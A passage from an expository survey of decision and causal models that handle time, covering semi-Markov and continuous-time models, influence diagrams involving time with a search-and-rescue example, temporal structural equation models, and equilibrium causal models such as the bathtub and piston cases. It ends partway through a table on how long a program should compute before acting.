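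Leong added the choice of treatment in 1994, with a modelling language for medicine called DynaMoL. The analyst draws a diagram of each treatment's effects on the patient, and DynaMoL translates the diagrams into a semi-Markov decision process. Leong tested it on an actual treatment decision for a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The case study compared strategies over the long term and looked for the best short-term treatment.

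### Dropping the fixed step

In a continuous-time Bayesian network, which has no time slices, each variable changes at random moments, at a rate that depends on the current values of its parents. If a stable patient gets worse at a constant rate q per month, the probability that he is still stable after t months is e^(−qt). With q = 0.105, his risk of getting worse is 0.10 over one month and 0.27 over three. The same rate gives the risk over any period, so the analyst does not have to choose a time step or convert probabilities between step lengths. Fast and slow variables can share a diagram, and two variables may influence each other directly. Tumour mass can affect general health while health affects tumour growth, because each affects the rate at which the other changes, not its value at the same instant.

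Even in continuous time, a constant rate of worsening still gives the patient's remaining stable time the same distribution however long he has already been stable. The analyst can correct this by dividing the stable state into hidden phases, so that patients in later phases are closer to getting worse. With five phases in sequence, each lasting two months on average, the mean stable time remains 10 months but the standard deviation falls from 10 months to about 4.5. The extra phases make the model larger, and exact calculation is already difficult because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of variables. These networks also need decision and utility nodes before a doctor can use them to choose a treatment.

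Continuous time also lets the doctor choose when to see the patient next, which the tumour model fixes at three months. De Saporta, Thierry d'Argenlieu and colleagues (2024) propose choosing the next visit date together with the treatment. They model cancer as a piecewise deterministic Markov process, in which the disease follows a fixed course between random jumps, such as a relapse. *A Monte-Carlo planning strategy for medical follow-up optimization* (2024) considers a similar choice for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Over the period studied, a visit every 15 days would mean 160 visits, and one every 60 days would mean 40. The study adapted a planning method for POMDPs that simulates possible futures instead of calculating a value for every belief. The method did better than a dynamic programming approach in 500 simulated patient histories per strategy, but this does not show that it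 would help real patients.

### Making memory and discounting part of the model

In most of these models, the analyst decides in advance what the decision maker remembers and how much the future counts. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, make both of them variables in the diagram. A structural causal decision process has three parts:

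1. a causal influence diagram for one period;
2. a variable in that diagram that serves as the discount factor;
3. a rule that says which variables at the end of one period become the starting values of the next.

Repeating the diagram gives a process of any length. The third part has to carry forward everything from the past that affects later utility. In one of Benthall and Lujan's examples, a consumer enjoys her spending less if she spent a lot in the previous period. The diagram must then carry forward her previous spending as well as her savings. The tumour model carries forward bone-marrow history for a similar reason.

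As in the cardiac-arrest example, the analyst can solve the last part first if the later decisions have the information they need. If each of two parts has 1,000 possible policies and the variable linking them has ten values, this takes about (1,000 × 10) + 1,000 = 11,000 evaluations instead of a million.

Another consumer sees how much money she has but not how much of her income is permanent. In the simplest version she has no memory, so she can judge her income only from her present funds. In a second version she can store a 0 or a 1 for the next period and chooses a rule for which to store. In a third she stores a numerical estimate, with a random error whose standard deviation r she chooses. Storing the estimate lowers her utility by 1/r each period, which is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.1. Benthall and Lujan compare her to a firm that pays for cloud storage. She decides how much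 to spend, how to update her estimate and how accurately to remember it, with different information for each decision.

Benthall and Lujan argue that a POMDP cannot represent this last problem, and that their structural causal decision process is therefore strictly more expressive. The usual solution to a POMDP assumes that the agent combines all its past observations by Bayes's rule and remembers the result without giving up any reward. In a structural causal decision process, the agent has only the information that the arrows provide. The analyst can include perfect Bayesian memory, leave memory out, or let the agent give up reward for as much memory as it wants. One period can also contain several decisions that use different memories.

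The argument is sound for a POMDP in which memory is perfect and carries no penalty, but part of the advantage predates Benthall and Lujan's work. Limited-memory diagrams had already dropped that assumption, and the tumour model already has memory variables. Van Gerven and Díez also note that analysts can solve a POMDP with a small controller, whose few internal states serve as its memory. Benthall and Lujan add the agent's choice of what to remember and a utility penalty for remembering it.

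The discount variable allows a consumer's patience to change over time. In Benthall and Lujan's example, the variable switches at random between a higher and a lower value, and the weight on a later period's utility is the product of all the discount factors before it. An analyst could also use the variable to represent duration. If the discount factor were 0.95 for one year, it would be 0.987 for a three-month period and 0.90 for a two-year period. Each period could then stand for a whole stay in one state of health, as in a semi-Markov model. Benthall and Lujan do not develop this use, and they leave efficient methods for solving their processes to future work.

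## A search and rescue mission with actions of different lengths

The running example in Broe and Jeppesen's thesis is a search for a person missing in Lost Dale, a fictional valley of forest and mountains. The director of the rescue service must decide which teams to call, when to start and where to search. The teams need different numbers of hours to arrive and to search, and a heat image that may show where the person is will not be ready until hour 48. Broe and Jeppesen represent time as a continuous variable, whereas the tumour and cardiac-arrest models divided it into equal steps.

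### Decisions with an end-time

Broe and Jeppesen call their diagram an influence diagram involving time. Calling out the teams is an instant decision, which takes no time. Searching is a timed action, so the Search decision has a time variable attached, called its end-time, for the hour when the search ends. Choosing when to start is a wait decision, a choice of how long to wait before the next decision. It also has an end-time, because the wait may last longer than the director planned. As in a semi-Markov model, an action can last a random length of time, but here later decisions can also depend on the hour.

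Helicopters arrive 12 hours after the person is reported missing, and dogs arrive after 18. If the director calls both, they are ready after 20 hours, because the teams need two more hours to agree on a joint plan. Helicopters can search the mountains in 18 hours, but trees block the view in the forest. Dogs need 36 hours to search the forest and 80 to search the mountains.

These are minimum times, to which the model adds a random delay with a chi-squared distribution, so short delays are likely and long ones rare. In dry weather the delay for dogs in the forest averages 5.5 hours, so their search takes 41.5 hours on average. Rain adds 8 hours to the minimum and snow adds 24. A chi-squared delay is never negative. Holbech Nielsen (2003), in a companion thesis also called *Influence Diagrams Involving Time*, points out that most methods for continuous variables assume normal distributions.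 These give every number some probability, including negative ones, so an action could end before it began.

Time also affects what the director knows and can do. A guarded arc is an information arc with a condition on the time, called a guard. The arc from the heat image to Search has the guard t ≥ 48, where t is the hour at which he makes the search decision. If he decides at hour 47, the arc is absent and he chooses without the image. A restriction arc removes options, so he cannot send dogs into the forest before they arrive.

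An ordinary influence diagram would need artificial values here, as in the reactor problem. *Solving Asymmetric Decision Problems with Influence Diagrams* (2013), first presented in 1994, calls this a serious drawback of such diagrams.

### Eight requirements for a diagram with a clock

Broe and Jeppesen set out eight things a diagram should be able to represent if time matters to the decision. Six come from *Representing Decision Problems Involving Time*, an earlier report they wrote with Holbech Nielsen. They added the last two in the thesis, with examples from software development.

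| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Time is a variable, and the decision maker can choose to wait | The director chooses when to start |
| 2. The options at a decision can depend on the time | No forest search is possible before the dogs arrive |
| 3. Other variables can affect when an action ends | Snow delays the search |
| 4. What the decision maker observes can depend on the time | The heat image is available from hour 48 |
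| 5. Time can change the probability of an event | The chance of survival falls by the hour |
| 6. Time can change a utility | A longer search costs more |
| 7. A utility can depend on a time after the last decision | Customers report faults some time after a program's release |
| 8. Time can change the order of two decisions | Whether a team designs a program or builds a prototype first depends on how long its analysis took |

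They also wanted the diagrams to be unambiguous, compact and easy to read. An earlier requirement, that the diagrams cover every decision problem involving time, was impossible to meet because nobody had defined that class of problems precisely.

They object that such problems clutter ordinary diagrams with arrows, that the resulting diagrams do not represent time as continuous, and that deadlines make the problems asymmetric. These objections show that ordinary diagrams are inconvenient more than that they cannot represent such problems. An end-time with only a few possible values can be an ordinary chance node, like the driller's uncertain delay, which meets requirements 3, 5, 6 and 7. Artificial values can meet requirements 2 and 4.

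The eighth requirement is harder to meet, because an ordinary diagram must have one path that fixes the order of all the decisions. *Representing and Solving Asymmetric Bayesian Decision Problems* (2013) notes that earlier definitions of asymmetry missed problems in which the order varies, although these are very common in troubleshooting. For example, a mechanic may choose the next repair according to what the last one showed.

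In the new framework, a node may have only one time variable as a parent, so a utility can depend on when an action ends but not directly on how long it lasted. Helicopters cost $500 for each hour of searching, and the thesis gives their cost as 500t. If t is the end-time, as the diagram implies, an 18-hour search costs $15,000 if it ends at hour 30 and $33,000 if it ends at hour 66, instead of $9,000 in both cases. An analyst can correct this with a second utility node that adds back $500 for every hour before the search starts. This correction works because the cost is proportional to time, and it would fail if the crew earned overtime after ten hours of searching.

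### Whether to wait for the heat image

The director can start as soon as the right team arrives and search without the image, or he can wait for the image and finish the search much later. The table leaves out bad weather and random delays.

| Search | Hours if he starts at once | Hours if he waits for the image |
|---|---|---|
| Mountains, by helicopter | 12 to 30 | 48 to 66 |
| Forest, by dogs | 18 to 54 | 48 to 84 |

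The thesis gives the probability of surviving for t hours in dry weather as 0.98ᵗ in the mountains and 0.995ᵗ in the forest. Waiting therefore lowers the chance that the person is alive at the end of the search from 0.55 to 0.26 in the mountains, and from 0.76 to 0.66 in the forest.

The image shows the right area with probability 0.8 if the person is in the forest and 0.9 if the person is in the mountains. To calculate the image's value, suppose that the director can search only one area, that either team is available at the hours above, and that searching the right area always finds the person. One of the thesis's three types of missing person is an average man, who is in the forest with probability 0.55. Without the image, the best choice is to send the dogs into the forest at once, which finds the man alive with probability 0.55 × 0.763 ≈ 0.42.

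Now suppose an analyst draws a static diagram with survival figures for a search that starts at once, and adds an ordinary information arc from the image to Search. The director then appears to have the image at hour 12, and the probability of finding the man alive is

(0.55 × 0.8 × 0.763) + (0.45 × 0.9 × 0.545) = 0.336 + 0.221 ≈ 0.56

With the survival figures for a search that starts at hour 48, it is

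(0.55 × 0.8 × 0.656) + (0.45 × 0.9 × 0.264) = 0.289 + 0.107 ≈ 0.40

In the static diagram, the image has a value of 14 percentage points, but waiting for it actually loses about 2 points. The table gives the same calculation for all three types.

| Missing person | Probability of being in the forest | Start at once, no image | Static diagram with a free image | Wait until hour 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
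| Lost girl | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Average man | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Danger-seeking man | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

The director should not wait for the image in any of these cases. For the lost girl, the image would be worthless even if it came at once, because he should search the forest whatever it shows. For the average man, waiting would be worthwhile if the image were ready by hour 41.

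Adding a decision, Start, with the options "at once" and "hour 48" repairs the static diagram. The image has the value "not ready" if he starts at once, and the chance of survival depends on when he starts. Two options are enough because any other delay lowers the chance of survival without bringing new information, and an analyst who sees this in advance does not need a continuous clock.

### Splitting the problem at its thresholds

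Broe and Jeppesen's solution method automatically finds the important moments. The director's options and information change only at hours 12, 18, 20 and 48, and the service gives up after a week, at hour 168. These thresholds divide the possible starting times into five windows.

| Start of the search | Areas open to helicopters alone | Areas open to dogs alone | Areas open to both teams | Image available? |
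|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hour 12 | None | None | None | No |
| 12 to 18 | Mountains | None | None | No |
| 18 to 20 | Mountains | Forest, mountains or both | None | No |
| 20 to 48 | Mountains | Forest, mountains or both | Forest, mountains or both | No |
| 48 to 168 | Mountains | Forest, mountains or both | Forest, mountains or both | Yes |

The method then works as follows:

1. Put the decisions in order as far as the arrows allow, and find the first time variable that a guard or restriction refers to.
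2. Make a copy of the diagram for each window of that variable. Keep a guarded arc if its guard is true in the window and delete it otherwise. Keep only the options that the restrictions allow.
3. Repeat this for later time variables until no guards or restrictions remain.
4. Solve each copy from the last decision backwards, averaging over the times as well as the chance nodes.
5. Join the results and choose the waiting time with the highest expected utility.

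In the rescue, only the copy for the last window has an arc from the image to Search. Each copy has a fixed order and fixed options. Broe and Jeppesen observe that a copy with only discrete variables is essentially an ordinary influence diagram, so existing methods can solve it once someone has dealt with the continuous times. The framework thus automates a repair that an analyst could make by hand, which is useful when a problem has many thresholds.

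However, the number of copies grows quickly with the number of time variables. One time variable with five windows gives five copies, two such variables give up to 25, and five give up to 3,125.

Even inside a window, the best choice can change with time. The method finds when the expected utilities of two options cross, and the policy then depends on whether the decision comes before or after that time. Suppose the heat camera is broken and both teams are waiting for fog to lift. The danger-seeking man is in the mountains with probability 0.8, so the director should normally send the helicopters there. But his chance of survival falls faster in the mountains than in the forest. If the search cannot start until after about hour 79, sending the dogs into the forest gives a better chance of finding him alive.

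### A million terms for one decision

Averaging over the continuous times is the hardest step. The integrals for chi-squared delays have no convenient exact formula, so Broe and Jeppesen draw random samples of each time and average the resulting utilities.

They demonstrate this on a problem much smaller than the rescue. It has one decision, between an action that takes at least 10 units of time and one that takes at least 15. The utility arrives after a further random delay, so there are two time variables. For each sampled end-time of the action, the method draws a full set of samples for the later time. With 1,000 samples of each, the expected utility is a sum of about a million terms, and a third time variable would raise this to a billion. They consider 1,000 a rather small sample and conclude that this way of solving the diagrams is intractable. They derive the formulas for the best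 policy but do not compute it.

That conclusion applies to their sampling scheme and does not show that the problem itself is hard. In the example, no decision comes between the two times, so a program could draw them as a pair and average over 1,000 pairs for each action. Nested samples are harder to avoid when a decision comes between two times and depends on the first, as in the rescue, where the director chooses an area after learning when the wait ended.

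Broe and Jeppesen consider other remedies, including polynomial approximations and dividing time into intervals that are shortest where the probabilities change most. They also suggest replacing the general framework with two smaller ones. The first would cover problems in which time changes the options, the observations or the order of decisions. The second would cover problems in which time changes only probabilities and utilities, such as the utilities for injured patients, and would need no splitting. Each would be easier to solve than the general framework, but the rescue mission needs the features of both.

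### When a guard removes the order

A guarded arc may be the only arrow that puts two decisions in order, so their order can be lost when the guard is false. For example, if the only path from decision A to decision B includes an arc with the guard t ≥ 10, then at t = 8 the arc is absent and the diagram doesn't show which decision comes first. Holbech Nielsen found this flaw in the joint report, which he co-wrote. The report required a path through all the decisions but did not ensure that the path would remain when a guard was false.

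He fixes the problem with new rules for reading the order, a definition of when a diagram is well defined, and a method for checking that it is. Broe and Jeppesen deal with it by requiring a path through all the decisions for every possible setting of the times. Both theses also allow the order to vary. Two decisions may have arrows in both directions, as long as the guards leave only one direction open when the decision maker reaches them.

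In Broe and Jeppesen's worked example of a varying order, which of two decisions comes first depends on whether a wait ends before time 10, so the method makes two copies of the diagram. They note that there is no reason to distinguish the results. The decision maker learns nothing and no time passes between the two decisions, so the best pair of choices is the same in either order, and the example doesn't show a case where the order matters.

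The theses also handle a late result differently from the joint report. Holbech Nielsen describes a farmer who orders a crop test that takes ten days. Before the result arrives, he sprays the field, which takes four days, and health rules then make him wait seven more before he can harvest. He therefore has the result when he decides about the harvest on day 11. In the joint report, later decisions inherit a guarded arc, so an arc from the result to the spraying decision with the guard t ≥ 10 also gives him the result at harvest. Broe and Jeppesen drop this rule because some guards, such as t ≤ 4, can never become true later. In their version, the analyst must draw a separate arc to the harvest decision, or the farmer in the model will make that decision without the result, even though it arrived the day before.

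Holbech Nielsen also developed a solution method that approximates the utility curves with polynomials (Taylor series) and uses Newton's method, a standard procedure for finding where a curve crosses zero. It uses no random samples or fixed intervals, but it can solve only some of the diagrams. He gives an example of a diagram that known algebraic methods cannot solve exactly.

### Observation still takes no time

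Actions have lengths in this framework, but observations do not. Holbech Nielsen treats an observed quantity as a snapshot of the world at the moment of observation, so chance nodes have no start or end. Under the framework's no-delay assumption, each decision starts when the previous one ends, and the decision maker observes everything available at that instant. The analyst therefore has to include any pause between decisions as a wait decision.

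The heat image therefore becomes available at hour 48 and takes no time to read. If an expert needed three hours to interpret it, the analyst would have to change the guard to t ≥ 51 or add the interpretation as a timed action. An uncertain delay is harder to represent than a fixed one, because a guard can refer only to the clock. The oil driller's laboratory took either one month or five, which no single threshold can represent. The analyst would have to return to an artificial value, "not ready", whose probability falls as time passes.

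The assumption is more restrictive when information arrives during an action. Suppose the dogs start searching the forest at hour 18. The image arrives at hour 48, six hours before they finish, and a real director could use it to redirect them. In the model, he cannot make another decision until the search ends, so the image cannot affect the search. The analyst could divide the search into six actions of six hours each, with a decision after each one. The director could then redirect the dogs at hour 48, but the diagram would in effect have time slices again.

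Broe and Jeppesen acknowledge a related limit. Their diagrams cannot represent a decision that must happen at a fixed time, such as a vote at noon, because the decision maker may be in the middle of a timed action then. They leave open whether he should abandon the action or miss the decision.

### Diagrams that free the order but have no clock

Later published work from Aalborg developed the idea of a flexible order without adding durations. Thomas Nielsen, who supervised both theses, co-wrote *Sequential Influence Diagrams* (Jensen, Nielsen and Shenoy, 2006) and a survey of decision diagrams (Jensen and Nielsen, 2013), but neither cites the theses. The case for influence diagrams involving time therefore rests mainly on two master's theses. Broe and Jeppesen had not implemented their version in software.

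In 2002, Jensen and Vomlelova had introduced unconstrained influence diagrams, which could leave the order of the driller's tests open. Jensen and colleagues give the example of a doctor who suspects diabetes and can order a blood test, a urine test, both or neither before deciding on treatment. An ordinary influence diagram needs two general decisions, "first test" and "second test", each with three options, and each result needs five possible values. An unconstrained influence diagram needs only one decision for each test.

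Its solution includes a next-step function, which gives the next decision to consider for each state of the doctor's information. In an example from Jensen and Nielsen with three tests, one finding at the initial examination leads to test B, then A, then C. The other finding leads to test C first, and the result of C determines which test follows.

Sequential influence diagrams combine this freedom with conditions on the arrows, which are much like guards but refer to earlier decisions and observations instead of the clock. Jensen and colleagues use them for a doctor who must choose a treatment by the end of the day, although a test result may be a day or two late. A chance node with the values "yes" and "no" shows whether the result is late. If it is, the treatment decision comes first, and otherwise the result does. This is enough to find the best treatment in each case. But a delay of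 one day and a delay of two have the same value, "yes", so she cannot use the diagram to decide whether postponing the treatment would be better.

Leaving out durations also affects which sequences the method considers. Jensen and colleagues rule out ordering both diabetes tests before seeing either result. They assume that observations are free, so the doctor loses nothing by looking at the first result before deciding on the second test. If tests take time, she may lose a good deal by waiting for the first result.

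Suppose each test costs 3 and takes two days, the first result makes the second test unnecessary half the time, and each day without treatment lowers the patient's utility by 3. If the doctor orders one test at a time, the average fee is 4.5 and the average wait is three days, for a total loss of 4.5 + 9 = 13.5. If she orders both at once, the fee is 6 and the wait is two days, for a total loss of 6 + 6 = 12. Ordering both at once is better whenever a day's delay lowers utility by more than 1.5, but the solution method for sequential influence diagrams discards that option before comparing utilities.

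## A treatment and a feedback loop that unfold over several steps

In the cases so far, time mattered mostly because it changed what the decision maker knew or could still do. It can also change what an action causes. *Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medicine that works only if the patient takes it on two consecutive days. A patient who takes it every other day never recovers, however many doses he takes.

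A diagram with a single node for "treated or not" therefore cannot predict whether he recovers, and neither can one that counts doses. There are 35 ways to spread three doses over a week, and in 25 of them two doses fall on consecutive days. The probability of recovery is 25/35, or about 0.71, only if the doctor picks the days at random. A doctor who knows how the medicine works can raise it to 1 by prescribing doses on consecutive days, while a Monday, Wednesday and Friday schedule lowers it to 0.

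For a two-day course, the analyst can repair the static diagram by giving each day its own decision node. For a week-long course, recovery would depend on seven such nodes, which have 128 combinations.

### Interventions with dates

Gladyshev and colleagues start from structural equation models, in which each variable's value is calculated from the values of other variables by an equation. Normally the analyst enters one value for each outside influence and gets one value for every other variable. In the temporal version, the analyst enters a series of values for each outside influence, one per time step, and gets a series for every other variable. Each equation uses values from the previous step.

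In the medicine example, recovery is 0 if the patient is ill, ½ if he is halfway to recovery after a single dose, and 1 if he has recovered. A dose moves him from 0 to ½ or from ½ to 1 at the next step. A step without a dose returns him to 0 unless he has already recovered. The table follows a patient who takes doses at steps 2, 4 and 5.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
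| Dose | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Recovery | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 |

The value ½ serves as a memory, like the count of minutes without blood flow in the cardiac-arrest model.

An intervention in this framework needs a date as well as a value. An extra dose at step 1 would have cured the patient by step 3, because he also took one at step 2. An extra dose at step 0 would have made no difference. (Gladyshev and colleagues attribute the early recovery to a dose at step 0, but by their own equations it takes a dose at step 1.)

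*Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation* (Gladyshev, Alechina and Logan, 2026) also ties causes to particular steps. It defines an event at one step as a cause of an outcome at another if both happened, replacing the event with a different event at the same step would have prevented the outcome, and no smaller part of the event passes the same test. By this definition, the doses at steps 4 and 5 are each a cause of the recovery at step 6, but the dose at step 2 is not.

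Some effects take more than one step. Gladyshev and colleagues prove that an analyst can rewrite any model with such delays as one with only one-step delays by adding variables that carry old values forward. The analyst also has to know how long a step is, as with time slices.

The framework has no instantaneous arcs, because it assumes each step is short enough to separate every cause from its effect. It has no probabilities or utilities, so a doctor can use it to predict the result of a treatment schedule but not to weigh an uncertain benefit against a side effect. It also cannot recover delays that are missing from an existing static model.

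### Why static models exclude feedback

In the medicine example, recovery depends on its own earlier value, so the graph of the equations contains a loop. The loop is harmless because going around it takes a time step, as it does for the heart rhythm in the cardiac-arrest model. Static models exclude loops because they have no time steps.

Without loops, an analyst can solve the equations one at a time, starting with the variables that depend on nothing else, and every variable gets exactly one value. With a loop, there may be several solutions or none. For example, suppose a thermostat keeps the heater on exactly when the room is cold, and the room is cold exactly when the heater is off. These rules contradict each other if both apply at the same moment, since the heater would be on exactly when it was off. If each rule takes one step to take effect, they describe an ordinary thermostat,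 with the heater on for two steps, off for two steps, and so on.

The budgets of two rival firms, like the prices and quantities in Shachter's example, therefore need dates before a static diagram can include both effects.

### Two firms that respond to each other

Suppose two firms set their advertising budgets, X and Y, in response to each other. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars:

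X = 2 + 0.5Y  and  Y = 1 + 0.5X

Solving the equations together gives X = 3.33 and Y = 2.67. Now suppose each firm responds to the other's budget from the previous period, and both start from zero.

| Period | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 3.125 | 2.5 |

An agency can pay 2.8 for a contract that brings in the first firm's whole budget for one period. The contract loses 0.8 in period 1 and 0.3 in period 2 and makes a profit only from period 3 onwards, although the simultaneous solution gives a profit of 0.53.

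With stronger responses, the simultaneous solution may never describe the firms at all:

X = 2 + 1.5Y  and  Y = 1 + X

The solution is now X = −7 and Y = −6, which makes no sense for budgets. Starting from zero, X takes the values 2, 3.5, 6.5, 8.75, 13.25 and grows without limit.

The difference comes from the product of the two response rates. With one-period lags, the gap from the simultaneous solution is multiplied by this product every two periods. For the first pair of firms, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the gap shrinks to a quarter of its size. For the second pair, it is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5, so the gap grows by half.

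Whether the firms' budgets settle can depend on the timing of their responses as well as on the equations. Suppose X = 10 − 2Y and Y = 1 + X, with the solution X = 2.67 and Y = 3.67. If the firms start near the solution, at X = 3 and Y = 4, and respond fully after one period, X then takes the values 2, 2, 4, 4, 0, 0, 8, and the swings keep growing. If each firm instead moves a tenth of the way towards its target in each period, both budgets settle at the solution.

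### When an arrow can stand for a settled process

One defence of the static form is that an arrow may summarise a process that has finished before anyone acts. In period 10, the first firm's budget is within 0.01 of 3.33, so if the agency signs its contract then, the earlier periods no longer matter.

Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, set out conditions under which this defence works. They consider systems without randomness that change continuously. The system must settle in a single state wherever it starts, and must still do so after any intervention the analyst wants to study. Each variable must also settle when all its direct causes are held fixed. They prove that a static causal model, which may contain loops, then gives the right final state with or without the intervention.

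One of their examples is a row of weights joined by springs, with friction. Suppose two weights hang between walls 3 metres apart, joined to each other and to the walls by three identical springs. Each weight comes to rest midway between its neighbours, so the first stops at 1 metre and the second at 2. If someone holds the second at 2.5 metres, the first settles at 1.25. Although each position depends on the other, the static equations still give the correct answer.

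The static model does not show how long the weights vibrate before they stop. Mooij and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that quite different processes can lead to the same static model. For the first pair of firms, the agency's contract becomes profitable in period 3 if the firms respond fully, but only in period 34 if they move a tenth of the way each time. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) raises a similar problem with advice to people whom an automated system has turned down, for example for a loan. A change that would eventually reverse the decision may take too long to be feasible.

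Some systems never settle, such as the standard model of wolves and rabbits, in which the two populations rise and fall indefinitely. If someone holds the number of wolves constant, the rabbits' growth rate is also constant, so the rabbits die out if there are many wolves and multiply without limit if there are few. Mooij and colleagues say the rabbits die out for every number of wolves except one, but their equation implies extinction only above that number.

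Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Beretta extends the approach to random processes but still requires them to be stable. *Interpretable Causal Graphical Models for Equilibrium Systems with Confounding* (Teh, Sadeghi and Soo, 2026) provides graphs for settled systems that may have hidden common causes.

### Intervening first or settling first

Even when a system settles, its causal structure may change in the process, as Iwasaki and Simon showed in 1994. Their best-known example is a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. The outflow depends on the water pressure at the drain, and the pressure depends on the depth. The depth keeps changing until the outflow equals the inflow.

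Suppose, in convenient units, that the pressure equals the depth and the outflow equals the drain opening times the square root of the pressure. With an inflow of 6 and an opening of 2, the water settles at a depth of 9. If someone widens the opening to 3, the outflow jumps to 9, then falls back to 6 as the depth drops to 4. The diagram should therefore have an arrow from the drain to the outflow for a decision about the next minute, but not for one about tomorrow. In *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, Dash (2003) found four correct causal structures for the bathtub at different time scales and recovered each from simulated data by changing the time step.

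Dash's main concern was a common shortcut. Analysts often build a causal model of a settled system and then use it to predict the effect of an intervention. In reality, the intervention disturbs the system, which then has to settle again. Write M for the model of the changing system, Do for fixing a variable and Equilibrate for letting the system settle. The shortcut is safe only if the order of the two operations makes no difference:

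Equilibrate(Do(M)) = Do(Equilibrate(M))

Dash proved that this does not hold for every model. His counterexample is a gas in a cylinder, under a movable piston with a weight on top. Once the piston is at rest, the weight determines the pressure, and the pressure and temperature determine the piston's height. Suppose the weight produces a pressure of 10 and, at the given temperature, pressure times height is always 100. The height is then 10. If someone pushes the piston down to a height of 5 and pins it there, the predicted pressure is still 10, because nothing in the settled model depends on the height. But the gas now fills half the space, so its actual pressure is 20.

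A second intervention has a worse result. In the settled model, a greater upward force on the piston means a higher pressure and so a lower piston. An engineer who wanted to lower the piston might therefore use a rod to double that force. The model predicts that the piston's height will fall to 5, but it shoots up out of the cylinder.

These results are compatible with those of Mooij and colleagues, because the piston does not meet their conditions. If the forces on it are held fixed and do not balance, its height never settles. Neither does the bathtub meet the conditions, since it overflows if the outflow is held below the inflow. Dash argued that such systems are common, and returned to the problem in *Restructuring Dynamic Causal Systems in Equilibrium* (2005). In the talk *Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026), Mooij used the bathtub to argue for graphs with separate nodes for variables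 and equations, partly because they make the meaning of fixing a variable less ambiguous.

An analyst who knows that someone may pin the piston can still use a static diagram. She adds a decision node, Pin, and makes the pressure depend on it, so the diagram gives a pressure of 10 for a free piston and 20 for one pinned at a height of 5. The shortcut fails when someone uses a settled model for an intervention that its author did not consider. This mistake is less likely with influence diagrams, because the analyst builds them around particular decisions.

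### Causes relative to a decision

Heckerman and Shachter made this dependence on decisions part of their definition of a cause. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 2013), first presented in 1994, uses the idea of a fixed set. For a set of decisions D, the fixed set F(D) contains every uncertain variable that will have the same value whatever the decision maker chooses. F(D | C) contains the variables that her choice cannot change as long as the variables in C keep the same values. C is then a set of causes of x, relative to D, if

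x ∉ F(D)  and  x ∈ F(D | C)

and no smaller part of C would do. In other words, her decisions can affect x, but only by way of C.

*A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 2013), first presented in 1995, refines the definition and applies it to a doctor who recommends a treatment. The recommendation can affect whether the patient is cured only through whether he takes the treatment, so taking it is a cause of the cure. A gene that influences his response is not a cause relative to this decision, because the doctor cannot change it. It could become one if gene therapy were among her options.

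The definition also clarifies what causes the pressure in the piston. The weight is a cause relative to a choice of weight for a free piston, but if the choice is where to pin the piston, the height is a cause and the weight is not.

Time enters this definition only as order, in that nobody can observe an effect of a decision before making the decision. Order is not enough for the bathtub, where the drain opening affects the outflow a minute later but not the next day. Heckerman and Shachter partly address this with the "clarity test" of decision analysis, which a variable passes if a clairvoyant could state its value without asking what it means. They suggest, for example, defining a patient's cardiovascular status as the average diameter of her major coronary arteries one year from now. By this standard, "outflow in one minute" and "outflow tomorrow" are two variables, and only the first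 responds to the drain.

The test also shows that "treated or not" is too vague a choice in the medicine example. In Heckerman and Shachter's framework, a choice and the state of the world together determine the result, but the same patient would recover on one treatment schedule and stay ill on another.

Both papers end by saying that they have "barely touched upon" time. The earlier one notes that many of its results still apply when two nodes represent the same variable at different times. The later one leaves open what happens when variables change over time, or when the decision maker follows a reactive plan, in which she makes observations between her actions. A doctor follows such a plan if she gives the second dose of the medicine only to patients who tolerate the first. The second dose is then partly an effect of the first, but in Heckerman and Shachter's framework nothing can cause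 a decision. An analyst can avoid this conflict by treating the whole plan as the decision and the second dose as one of its results.

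## An agent whose surroundings change while it computes

So far, the delays have come from laboratories, ambulances, drugs and search teams. Working out what to do also takes time. Static influence diagrams leave this time out too, as do standard Markov decision processes, which are POMDPs with no hidden states. Both assume that the situation doesn't change between the decision maker's observation and her action.

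This does no harm if she has worked out her whole policy in advance, as in the umbrella problem. But a complete policy can be far too large to prepare, as in the tumour model. She then has to compute part of it after the observation, while the situation changes.

### Planning beforehand and replanning on the spot

Agosta examined how influence diagrams represent the sequence of events both when someone makes a plan and when she carries it out. Agosta and Desimone's earlier paper on cleaning up oil spills for the US Coast Guard, *Some questions about interpreting plans as multi-stage influence diagrams*, shows why the difference matters. In "plan time", the planner has only a forecast of how the oil will spread. Once surveillance shows where the oil has gone, she may have to replan while it keeps spreading.

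If floating booms don't contain the oil within the first few hours, it spreads too fast for the supply of booms, and the remaining ones are more useful for protecting sensitive parts of the shore. A planner who spent those hours computing the best way to contain the oil would get the answer too late to use it. Agosta and Desimone therefore say that more information cannot make a decision maker worse off only when computation has no cost.

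Agosta's later paper *Constraining Influence Diagram Structure by Generative Planning* (2013) treats the limits of the software as fixed and looks for the best plan within them. A planning program first works out which equipment can be where, and in what order. The influence diagram then compares only those options, which makes it much easier to solve. This shortens the computation, but the diagram still does not show how long it takes.

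### When to stop computing

Suppose a program is working out how to respond to a situation. The figures are invented. After k seconds, its answer is right with probability 1 − 0.5ᵏ. The situation changes with probability 0.1 each second, and any change makes the answer useless. The probability that the answer is both right and in time is therefore

(1 − 0.5ᵏ) × 0.9ᵏ

| Seconds of computing | Answer is right | Situation is unchanged | Both |
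|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
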